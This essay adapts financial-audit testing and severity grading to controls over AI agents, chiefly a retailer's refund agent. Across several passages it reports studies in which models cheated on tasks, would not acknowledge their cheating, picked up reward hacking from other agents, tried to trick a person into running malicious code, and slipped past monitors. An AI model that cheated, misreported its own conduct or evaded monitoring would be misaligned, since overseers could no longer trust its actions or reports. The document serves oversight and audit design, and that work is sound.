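Financial auditors test controls in four ways. The PCAOB ranks them by the strength of the evidence they usually produce, from weakest to strongest: inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading the records) and reperformance (carrying out the control again). The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) reproduces Auditing Standard No. 2, which has since been replaced but explains the methods at length.

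Inquiry is never enough by itself. The standard's example is a sales manager whose job includes investigating invoices with odd profit margins. He will presumably say yes if asked whether he does this, so the auditor should also read the reports he used and check what he did about the odd invoices. It helps a little to ask better questions, and auditors should ask what errors a person looks for and which ones they have found. If an approver has never found an error, either the earlier controls are very good or the approver doesn't know what to look for.

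Asking the agent is even less useful. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 test runs, and the cheating rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules. Even so, an attester can treat an agent's account of its own behaviour only as a lead to follow up.

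Observation gives better evidence, but only about the period observed. An attester who watches a supervisor for a morning learns that the supervisor can check refunds properly, but the supervisor may not do so at other times, since most people are more careful when an auditor is watching.

Inspection can cover the whole year, but only what somebody recorded. The PCAOB warned in 2004 that a signature on a bundle of invoices does not prove that the signer read them. Similarly, a click on an "approve" button does not prove that a supervisor read the request. Timestamps may reveal more, because a supervisor who approved 40 refunds in two minutes cannot have read the requests.

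In reperformance, the attester takes a refund the supervisor approved, opens the same order and return records, and independently decides whether the policy allowed it. This is slow, but it is the only one of the four methods that directly checks whether the decision was right.

Before testing individual controls, auditors usually do a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish using the same documents and systems as the staff. For a refund, the attester would trace the request from the customer's message through the agent's search for the order, its decision, the monitor, any staff approval, the payment and the entry in the accounts. The attester may find a step that nobody had listed, such as a second agent that fills in the bank details.

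One walkthrough is often enough for a fixed process, but an agent may handle the same request differently next time. The attester should therefore walk through several requests, including a telephone refund and a request the agent refuses. The 2004 standard also called for auditors to consider walking through transactions from before and after a significant change to the process.

### Fitting the test to the control

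The four methods apply to every kind of control on an agent, though what they involve varies a lot:

| Control | Inquiry | Observation | Inspection | Performing the control again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Ask which errors the approver has found | Watch a batch of approvals | Check how long each approval took | Decide a sample of requests afresh |
| Permission limits | Ask who can change the limit | Watch an administrator open the settings | Read the permissions that the system grants | Request a refund above the limit by every route |
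| Monitoring | Ask what the monitor should flag | Watch staff handle alerts | Trace old alerts to what staff did about them | Plant known bad refunds |
| Logs | Ask which actions the log omits | Watch an action appear in the log | Compare the log with the bank's records | Carry out known actions and look for each one |
| Shutdown | Ask who can stop the agent at night | Watch a drill | Read the times of past shutdowns | Order a stop without warning and time it |
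| Model changes | Ask how staff learn of a change | Watch a change go through | Compare the versions in use with the approvals | Submit an unapproved change to a test copy |

To test a permission limit, the attester first has to establish whether it exists anywhere outside the agent's instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more often with an order than without one. These rates don't carry over to refunds, which are very different from hacking puzzles. But if the retailer has only told its agent not to pay more than $500 without approval, the attester should not count that instruction as a limit, because the agent may not follow it.

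The limit is easy to test if the payment system enforces it. The 2004 standard accepted that a single test of an automated control could be enough, provided the company's general controls over its software worked. This still seems reasonable for ordinary software, as long as the attester tests each route separately and includes awkward cases, such as a refund of $501 or two refunds of $300 on the same order. A single test is not enough for a monitor built on an AI model, because the monitor might flag one refund and later pass an identical one.

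Logs need their own test because most of the other tests depend on them. A sample drawn from the log can't include an action the log left out, so the attester should also sample payments from the bank's records and trace them back to the log. Suppose the bank's records show 40,000 refunds in a month and the log shows 39,400. At an average of $150, the missing 600 are worth $90,000 a month, or $1.08 million a year. If all of them were wrongful, they would exceed the retailer's $1 million threshold. The attester can't rule that out from the log, although a gap of 1.5% is easy to dismiss as a technical fault.

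To test shutdown, the attester should measure the time from the shutdown order to the agent's last action, including payments already in the queue and the actions of any other agents it has started. The refund agent makes about 55 refunds an hour. If stopping it takes two hours because the only person with the password is asleep, it will pay out about 110 more refunds, worth about $16,000. A retailer can tolerate that loss, but an agent that deletes files could do far more damage in that time.

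### How many tests are enough

Suppose a control fails in a share *p* of cases, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that one test goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tests in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attester wants a clean run to be unlikely if the control is bad, with a probability of at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

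For a 5% failure rate this comes to 58.4, so the attester needs 59 tests. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none may fail | Tests needed if one may fail | Failures at that rate in 24,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 24 |

The 95% confidence is a property of the method. If attesters used the method on many controls that failed 5% of the time, they would wrongly pass at most about one in 20 of them. The figure does not mean that a passing control has a 95% chance of being good.

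The attester also has to choose a row and column before starting. Running 59 tests and then, if one fails, running another 34 to reach the 93 that allow for one failure makes a bad control more likely to pass. A control that fails 5% of the time would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

For large populations, sample size hardly depends on the number of transactions, as the SEC text also notes. The same 59 tests would do for 24,000 approvals or for 24 million, but a 5% failure rate across 24 million approvals means 1.2 million failures. Agents can work fast enough that even an acceptable failure rate produces too many failures, so the attester should set the acceptable rate based on how much harm the claim allows.

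The retailer's attester picks 60 of the year's 24,000 staff-approved refunds at random, decides each one afresh, and finds that the policy allowed all 60. Auditors would accept a sample of this size or smaller for many accounting controls. But 60 correct approvals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9%, or about 1,170 wrongful refunds a year. At an average of $800 each, those would cost about $935,000, nearly the whole $1 million.

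### Whether approvers read what they approve

The 60 clean approvals are even weaker evidence that the supervisors read the requests. If 2% of the large requests break the policy, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will produce 60 clean approvals about 30% of the time.

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often people catch an agent's bad requests seems to be thin, even though many companies rely on human approval as their main safeguard. The evidence that exists gives some cause for concern. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers UK government tests in which the agents' unauthorised actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. A refund agent has much less reason to mislead anyone, but a supervisor who sees only the agent's summary of a case relies on it for the facts and will repeat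 the agent's mistakes, even if the agent is honest. The attester should check that the approval screen shows the original order and the return record.

The attester can also check the workload with simple arithmetic. Two thousand approvals a month is about 95 per working day. At five minutes each, they would take one person nearly eight hours of each day. If the retailer has given the job to a manager who also runs the customer service desk, the manager probably isn't reading them carefully.

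The best way to test a control is with planted test cases, which are known bad actions inserted to see whether the control stops them. The attester submits refund requests that break the policy and counts how many the supervisors reject. It uses customer accounts it controls, so that any money paid can be returned. Sixty test requests over a year would be about one request in 400, few enough that supervisors could not easily guess which ones were tests.

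Even a few planted requests are informative. If supervisors rejected 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but they would clearly have been reading the requests. Sharing the results afterwards might keep supervisors more alert, although the next test would then partly measure the effect of the last one.

### Testing the monitor with planted cases

The retailer's claim depends mainly on the monitor. To test the monitor, the attester plants 50 wrongful refunds below $500. The monitor flags 45 of them, so its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 4% to 21%.

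Whether that is good enough depends on the retailer's claim. If wrongful refunds below $500 would cost $2.1 million a year without a monitor, as assumed earlier, a monitor that misses 10% of them would let through about $210,000 a year, and one that misses 21% would let through about $450,000. Both figures assume that staff stop every flagged refund before payment and that the missed refunds are of average size.

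The monitor therefore looks adequate by itself, even at the unfavorable end of the interval. But the approvals could account for another $935,000, which brings the sum of the two upper limits to nearly $1.4 million. This sum is too pessimistic, because both controls are unlikely to be at their worst at once, but the attester still can't reasonably say that the evidence supports the claim. If the attester reperformed 299 approvals instead of 60 and still found no failures, the limit for approvals would fall to about $190,000 and the total to about $640,000. Testing more approvals would strengthen the claim more than improving the monitor would, even though the approvals look like the better control.

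The attester should also plant some proper refunds, because a monitor that flagged every refund would catch all 50 wrongful ones and still be useless. Flagging even 5% of the 38,000 smaller refunds each month would give staff 1,900 more cases to check, which would nearly double their work and probably make them less careful.

### Why the result covers only what the tester planted

The 10% miss rate applies to those 50 refunds and others like them. Suppose that 20 were duplicates, 20 exceeded the price of the goods and 10 went to the wrong account, and that all five misses were in the last group. The monitor then missed half the refunds to wrong accounts, though with only ten cases, the interval for that group runs from 24% to 76%. If half of the retailer's real wrongful refunds go to wrong accounts, the same results imply an overall miss rate of 25%.

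If the attester planted no refunds for goods that customers never sent back, the test doesn't show whether the control catches them, even though they may be the most common kind of improper refund.

Choosing the cases is therefore the hardest part of the test. The attester can start from the list of ways a wrongful refund could arise and plant several cases for each. Past incidents at the retailer and elsewhere also help. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents that users reported in public posts. It labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, with some incidents in more than one category. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model did the labelling, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common each failure is. The collection can still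 suggest cases an attester would otherwise miss, such as overeager agents when the attester has thought only about dishonest ones.

The retailer should not see the test cases in advance, and the attester should not reuse them. A vendor can adjust its monitor until it catches every case from last year's test without making it any better at catching new ones. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to be protected against this kind of gaming. Similarly, under the 2004 standard, financial auditors had to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies could not predict them.

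### A prescribing pilot in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which is a permission limit. Physician review loosens in three stages, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

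If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be as high as 3.0% when prior approval ends. No errors in 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%, but after the first 100, the physicians can find a wrong prescription only once the patient has it. That risk seems acceptable for an acne cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

Utah was stricter in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, which manages drug benefits, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly reviews. If they found no errors, the upper limits on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. Doctronic must also report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, alongside the physician's decisions,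 which is good evidence of how often the two disagree. If they never disagreed, though, the state would need planted cases to tell whether the physicians were still reading the requests.

These limits cover only the errors that physicians notice. If they notice half, then after 500 clean reviews in the acne pilot, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.2%. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, for example if people with mild acne and no other medical conditions sign up first. 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harm reliably. If one patient in 2,000 had a serious reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, the chance of seeing even one case among the 500 would be only 22%.

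The weekly sample is potentially the most valuable stage because it can continue as the AI changes, but its value depends on its size. At 20 prescriptions a week, collecting the 299 clean results that rule out a 1% error rate would take 15 weeks, and the company might have changed the model by then.

None of this amounts to an attestation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates the company's own safety protocol, lasts for 12 months from launch, and is explicitly not a state endorsement of the technology. But the staged review is sensible, and the retailer could copy it by having staff approve all of a new agent's refunds at first and raise the limit to $500 only after enough clean results.

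### When failures come together

All these sample sizes assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. This is roughly true of a tired clerk's mistakes, but an agent may repeat the same mistake a thousand times in an afternoon because of one bad update, and several agents may share a model and therefore its faults.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A monitor could therefore pass a test by blocking a bad action while other agents learned from the blocked attempt.

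Correlated tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the attester had drawn its 60 approvals as 12 batches of five, each batch from one supervisor on one morning. If all five approvals in a batch always succeed or fail together, the attester has in effect run only 12 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to 22%. For batches of *m* tests, with a correlation of *r* between tests in the same batch, a rough rule is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 approvals provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the limit is 14%.

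The attester can reduce the problem by spreading the sample over different days, supervisors and versions of the agent. Because an average over the year could hide a serious failure that lasted only a few hours, the attester should also examine the worst days, such as those with the most alerts or customer complaints, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

### Testing again after the model changes

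A company can replace the model behind its agent in a few minutes, and the replacement may behave very differently. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published how often agents built on each of 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

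| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Small differences between models mean little, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Agents may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use. The large differences are hard to attribute to these limitations, and some are between models from the same developer. A retailer that moved from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have an agent that cheated less than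 a third as often in these tests, but if it chose Gemini 4 Hydrogen over Gemini 4 Neon, its agent would be one that cheated more than twice as often.

The retailer's monitor may be as good as before and still let through far more bad actions. Suppose it misses 10% of them. In 10,000 tasks, an agent that misbehaves 0.8% of the time takes 80 bad actions and gets 8 past the monitor. At 8.0%, it takes 800 and gets 80 past. The new agent may also fail in ways that the old planted cases did not cover, in which case the 10% miss rate no longer holds.

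The retailer also cannot assume that a model that does well on one measure will do well on another. Faisal notes that the models ranked differently in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest in those tests. For an agent that reads messages from customers who want money, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than a low cheating rate.

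Brundage and colleagues argue that major changes such as new releases should trigger a review. The review need not repeat every test. A payment system that held a $501 refund under the old model will hold it under the new one, provided nobody has changed the agent's permissions. But the attester should rerun the planted cases that test the monitor and add new ones for the mistakes the new model tends to make. Software can submit thousands of these cases overnight.

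Approvals are harder to retest because a person has to decide each one. If the retailer replaces the model in July, the new model will have handled only about half of a 60-refund sample spread over the year. Even if all 30 of those approvals are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The attester could combine the two halves if the new agent sends supervisors much the same requests as the old one. If the requests have changed, for example because the new agent writes more persuasive summaries, the attester needs a new sample.

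## Judging how serious a control failure is

An attester who tests enough controls will find some that failed at least once. Not every failure justifies an adverse opinion, so someone has to grade how serious each one is, and management tends to grade its own failures leniently. Financial auditors have an established grading method, which works fairly well for the retailer's refund agent but less well for agents that can do lasting harm.

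### Likelihood, size and other controls

The PCAOB's standard grades a deficiency by how likely an error is to get past the company's controls and how large that error could be. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) shows likelihood and size on a grid, with material weaknesses in the corner where both are high. A frequent error of a few dollars is not a material weakness, nor is an enormous error with only a slight chance of happening.

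To judge the likelihood, the auditor considers facts such as how easily someone could steal the asset, how much judgment goes into determining the amount, and whether other controls depend on the faulty one. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage. To judge the size, the auditor considers how much money is exposed to the fault now and how much is likely to be exposed in future. If the retailer plans to have its agent handle twice as many refunds next year, a fault is more serious than it would be if the volume stayed the same.

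The auditor then asks whether another control, called a compensating control, is precise enough to catch an error of material size. Suppose the retailer's staff compare each week's refunds with the goods returned, but investigate only gaps above $100,000. Wrongful refunds of $90,000 a week would go unnoticed and cost $4.7 million a year. To support the retailer's claim that wrongful refunds stay below $1 million a year, staff would have to investigate weekly gaps above about $19,000.

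Finally, the auditor combines deficiencies that affect the same part of the accounts, because several modest ones can add up to a material weakness.

### What could have happened

A material weakness can exist before anything has gone wrong, but this principle is hard to apply to a client whose accounts look fine.

Magnum Hunter Resources, an oil and gas company, grew from $6 million in revenue in 2009 to more than $100 million in 2011, largely through acquisitions. Its accounting staff could not keep up, and from November 2011 it stopped closing its books every month. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wayne Gray, CPA* (2016), a consultant warned that the pressure on staff created a "substantial risk" of error. Gray, the partner in charge of the audit, told the audit committee that the company lacked adequate internal control over financial reporting. Yet the consultant, the finance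 executives and Gray all classified the staffing shortage as a significant deficiency, which companies do not have to disclose, and the company told investors that its controls were effective.

The executives and Gray relied partly on the fact that nobody had found a material error. The SEC said Gray had misapplied the standard, and he settled without admitting or denying its findings. He had also noted that the company had recently hired more accountants and that its existing ones were competent. These are fair points, but they don't show that the staff could handle the company's transaction volume at the time.

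If a company's agent runs for six months without a monitor and apparently does nothing wrong, the missing monitor is equally serious whether the agent is very good or the company was lucky. The company will be tempted to argue that the failure was minor because nothing seemed to go wrong.

### Indicators of a material weakness

The PCAOB lists four circumstances that should make an auditor suspect a material weakness. Each has a rough equivalent for agents:

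| Indicator in the PCAOB's standard | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Senior managers commit fraud of any size | Senior managers knowingly switch off or bypass a control |
| The company restates its accounts to correct a material error | The company withdraws an earlier claim that its agents were under control |
| The auditor finds a material error that the company's controls would have missed | The attester finds a serious failure that the company's controls would have missed |
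| The audit committee's oversight is ineffective | No director or committee effectively oversees the agents |

The auditor must also consider whether the deficiency might prevent prudent officials, "in the conduct of their own affairs", from being reasonably sure that the company records its transactions properly. If it might, that is another indicator.

An indicator alone does not determine the grade. Fraud by a senior manager counts as an indicator even if the amount is tiny, because it raises doubts about everything else that manager oversees. The same reasoning applies to a manager who switches off the refund monitor to clear a backlog, even if no wrongful refund gets through that day.

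### Grading the refund agent

Suppose that 0.5% of the retailer's $72 million in annual refunds, or $360,000, would be wrongful if nothing stopped them. In the attester's test, the monitor missed 10% of the planted refunds, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. If the monitor performs equally well on refunds of all sizes, it would let through $36,000 a year, or about $77,000 at the top of the interval. Both amounts are far below $1 million, so the monitor has a deficiency but not a material weakness.

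*A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004), written by representatives of nine firms, including the Big Four, and the accounting professor William Messier, proposes similar arithmetic. It multiplies the amount exposed to a fault by the highest plausible failure rate given the test results. The answer depends heavily on what the grader counts as exposed. Multiplying all $72 million by 21% gives about $15 million, but this treats every refund as wrongful. The framework also allows other methods that take likelihood into account. Counting only the refunds that might be wrongful seems more sensible, though somebody then has to estimate the 0.5%.

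The nine firms also presumed that an error of at least 20% of the material amount was more than inconsequential, which under the rules of the time generally meant at least a significant deficiency. For the retailer, that would be $200,000. The PCAOB has since dropped the wording about inconsequential errors, but 20% is still a useful guide to which failures the directors should hear about. Under the earlier, more pessimistic assumption that 4% of the money refunded without approval would be wrongful, the monitor could let through up to $450,000 in wrongful refunds. The directors should hear about that, though it is not a material weakness.

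### A model change without sign-off

Now suppose the retailer changed the agent's model four times during the year, and one change went live without a manager's sign-off. The nine firms would presume a deficiency from this single miss, because staff perform the control less often than daily. Four changes are also too few to show how often staff skip the sign-off, and the true rate could be as high as 75%.

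A manager's sign-off doesn't stop any refund directly, so its absence matters only through its effect on other controls. Accountants call such controls general IT controls. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) describes them as supporting the continued operation of automated controls. The nine firms warned against using their framework to judge failures of these controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) offers a separate method, which traces a failure step by step to the harm it could cause.

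For the retailer, the attester would ask whether anyone else had checked the new model, whether the monitor might miss its mistakes, and whether the resulting wrongful refunds could exceed $1 million before anyone noticed. The missed sign-off is a material weakness only if there is a reasonable possibility of failure at every step.

A 2019 disclosure on Liberty Broadband's website describes a comparable case in financial reporting. Controls over access to important systems had not worked consistently. The company also treated the controls that relied on those systems as ineffective, because the fault could have affected them.

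This example assumes that nobody else checked the retailer's new model, that a bad change could raise wrongful refunds to 8% of the amount paid out, and that the retailer would take three months to notice. The agent pays out $18 million in three months, so $1.44 million of that could be wrongful. The attester has tested the monitor only with the old model, so cannot count it as a compensating control. The missed sign-off is therefore a material weakness, even if the new model caused no losses. Because the retailer's claim covers the whole year, fixing the sign-off process in December would not change the grade.

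Auditors consider the full $1.44 million that a bad model change could cost, without discounting it for the chance that the change is fine. If one unchecked change in ten were bad, the average loss would be only $144,000, but the deficiency is a material weakness once there is a reasonable possibility of a loss above the threshold.

All these inputs are assumptions, and changing just one can change the grade:

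| Assumption changed | Possible wrongful refunds | Material weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.44 million | Yes |
| A bad model raises wrongful refunds to 5% instead of 8% | $900,000 | No |
| The retailer would notice after one month | $480,000 | No |
| A new test shows that the monitor misses at most 21% of the new model's wrongful refunds | About $310,000 | No |

The attester can do most about the last assumption. Nobody knows how bad a flawed model would have been, but planted test cases can show how well the monitor catches the mistakes such a model might make. A retailer facing an adverse opinion would have good reason to pay for that test.

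Attesters should also combine deficiencies, as the $900,000 case shows. If the missing control over gift cards could cost another $150,000, the two deficiencies together would exceed the threshold even though neither would alone.

### Where the method fits agents badly

Under the PCAOB's definition, a failure with only a slight chance of happening is not a material weakness, however much damage it would do. This rule is tolerable for accounts, which a company can restate, but much less so for an agent that could permanently delete a hospital's records. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use such agents, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing its records. Every hospital's attester could reasonably call the chance slight, yet about five hospitals a year would lose their records. The likelihood required for a material weakness should therefore be lower when the harm is more severe and irreversible.

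Many small failures can also have one cause. Financial auditors group deficiencies mainly by the account they affect, which could separate failures that share a cause. Suppose the retailer's agents for refunds, stock orders and discounts all use the same model, and a bad update to it could cost $400,000 through each agent. Each loss looks tolerable to someone who grades the agents separately, but the update could cost $1.2 million in total. The attester should therefore group failures by cause as well as by the kind of harm.

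The attester should find out why a control failed before treating a single failed test as isolated. The Institute of Internal Auditors says that, depending on how often the control runs, a further sample without failures may allow the tester to treat the first failure as isolated. That is reasonable if the control failed because a clerk was distracted one morning. But if an agent fails whenever a customer writes in Portuguese, a second sample with no Portuguese messages won't reveal the problem.

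Harm to outsiders is also hard to judge, because the company's own losses may be a poor measure of it. The PCAOB's test of what would satisfy prudent officials would not help much if those officials considered only the company's affairs. If a clinic's agent could leak psychiatric notes, it would be better to ask whether a prudent patient who knew about the deficiency would still let the clinic hold their notes.

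The lack of history may be the most common problem. An auditor can look at an account's past errors, but a model released last month has no record at this retailer. Without a record, the assessor can follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' suggestion to presume that a failed key control is a material weakness, then look for evidence that it is not. The reason for this presumption is that the company had already judged the control necessary.

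Applying this presumption to every new agent could produce so many adverse opinions that readers would start ignoring them. A company can avoid this by limiting the losses a new model could cause. If the retailer gave an unproven model only 10% of its refunds for the first month, the model would handle $600,000. Even if all those refunds were wrongful, they would not exceed the $1 million threshold by themselves, so nobody would need to estimate how likely the model was to fail.

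### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgment

A scheme for agents could avoid some of these estimates by automatically classifying certain events as material weaknesses. One such event might be any irreversible action an agent takes without the required approval.

In financial auditing, the PCAOB's 2004 standard listed "strong indicators" of a material weakness, including serious deficiencies that management had left uncorrected for too long. Each one counted as at least a significant deficiency. When the PCAOB revised the standard, at least one commenter wanted several of the indicators to count as material weaknesses in all circumstances. A few wanted to remove the list because they thought auditors were overlooking weaknesses that were not on it. *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) shortened the list, dropped the word "strong" and told auditors not to use the list as a checklist.

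It is hard to tell whether this improved the grading. Adverse opinions became rarer after 2007, but they had been falling since 2004.

The best argument for triggers is that pressure sways judgment. The nine firms conceded that different people could apply their framework to similar facts and reach different conclusions. In the refund example, the grade depends on whether a bad model would raise wrongful refunds to 8% or 5%. The retailer would presumably argue for 5%, and it may be paying the attester. With a trigger, there is much less to argue about, and companies know in advance which failures they cannot explain away.

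But a rigid trigger will sometimes require an adverse opinion that is useless to customers, such as when an agent permanently deletes a duplicate marketing photo without approval. Triggers can also discourage record-keeping, since a company that doesn't log deletions will never have to report one. And a trigger that depends on an event comes too late. Some commenters told the PCAOB in 2007 that auditors often identified a material weakness only after discovering a material misstatement. An attester who waits for an agent to delete something important would make the same mistake.

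Basing the trigger on the control would be better. A company whose agent can permanently delete patients' records without approval would then have a material weakness, whether or not the agent has deleted any. The attester can test for the weakness in a copy of the system, and the company can't avoid the trigger by keeping poor logs. Automatic triggers should probably cover only a few harms that are severe and irreversible.

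For other serious failures, such as the missed sign-off, the Institute of Internal Auditors' presumption seems a good compromise. It treats the failure as a material weakness unless the company can produce evidence that it is not one. The company should have to give its reasons in writing, where others can challenge them. SEC staff already question companies' reasoning in this way for financial reporting. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reproduces a staff comment asking a company to describe in detail how it evaluated a deficiency's severity. The retailer could rebut the presumption with a new test of its monitor, but not by pointing out that it had lost no money.

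## Choosing who attests and what access they get

Whoever rates the severity of a control failure needs the skill to estimate how much harm it could do, access to the facts, and enough independence to disagree with the company, which would prefer a low estimate. It also matters who can sue over a careless estimate.

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly do the job:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Access | Liability |
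|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Knows the business, may lack AI skills | Weak, since its staff work for the company | The widest | Falls on the company itself |
| Accounting firms | Strong on controls and sampling, weaker on AI models | The company pays them, under strict rules on conflicts | Wide, because they can refuse to give an opinion without it | Investors can sue and regulators can fine them |
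| Security assessors | Strong on break-ins and permissions, weaker on bad decisions within an agent's authority | The company pays them and may also buy repairs from them | Deep, within limits the company sets | Usually capped by contract |
| AI evaluation nonprofits | Strong on models, little experience of ordinary business controls | Often unpaid, but they depend on the company's goodwill | Negotiated case by case | Unclear, and they have little money to pay damages |
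| Government examiners | Varies, since AI specialists are scarce and expensive | No payment from the company, but exposed to politics | Can be compulsory | Hard to sue |

For the refund agent, the best choice is probably an accounting firm that brings in a security specialist. Most of the work is checking approvals, logs and payment limits, which accountants have done for decades. The firm needs the specialist because an accountant might not think to test the agent by hiding instructions in a customer's message. A security tester without an accountant might show that nobody can break into the payment system but never consider the $150 refund for goods the customer kept.

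A government examiner makes more sense for a hospital whose agent can delete patients' records. The patients did not choose the agent or the attester, and an examiner with legal powers does not need the hospital's permission to inspect its controls. Finding qualified examiners is difficult but possible, as the UK's AISI has shown by testing the most advanced models.

Liability is the least settled of the four. Investors who relied on a misleading audit opinion can sue the auditor, but a patient harmed by an agent may have no claim against the attester, whose contract is with the hospital. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for their auditing scheme. Attesters who face too little liability have less reason to be careful, but too much could leave nobody willing to give an opinion.

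### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Internal audit is a company's own team for checking its governance, risk management and controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for developers of the most advanced models. In this design, the team reports directly to the board of directors, not to the managers whose controls it checks. The team's head, the chief audit executive, proposes a review plan, and the board approves it.

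The plan can cover three layers: the model's own behaviour; the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and monitoring; and governance, such as who may approve a release or override a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model as the most expensive of the three and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of the surrounding systems stay valid for longer and suit people with ordinary IT audit skills. This helps the retailer, because nearly all its controls are there.

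The team can be made up of employees, an outside provider, or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee lead the team and hire outside specialists, because the company can then vary how much access each person gets. For example, an outsider might read policies and interview staff, while only employees open the code and raw logs.

An internal team can find things that outsiders miss, as one of WorldCom's internal auditors did. At OpenAI, an internal review of whether monitoring covered every place agents ran could have exposed the gap before the Hugging Face incident. But the team's members still depend on the company for their pay and careers, and a board that a founder controls may not protect them much. Internal audit can therefore improve the management assessment and save the outside attester some work, but it can't replace the attester.

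### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. Evaluators also worked under restrictive terms. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors needed written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay them regardless of their findings.

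Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from the agents that these companies use themselves.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

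In November OpenAI named four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The individual terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

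| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, including what OpenAI's monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
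| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
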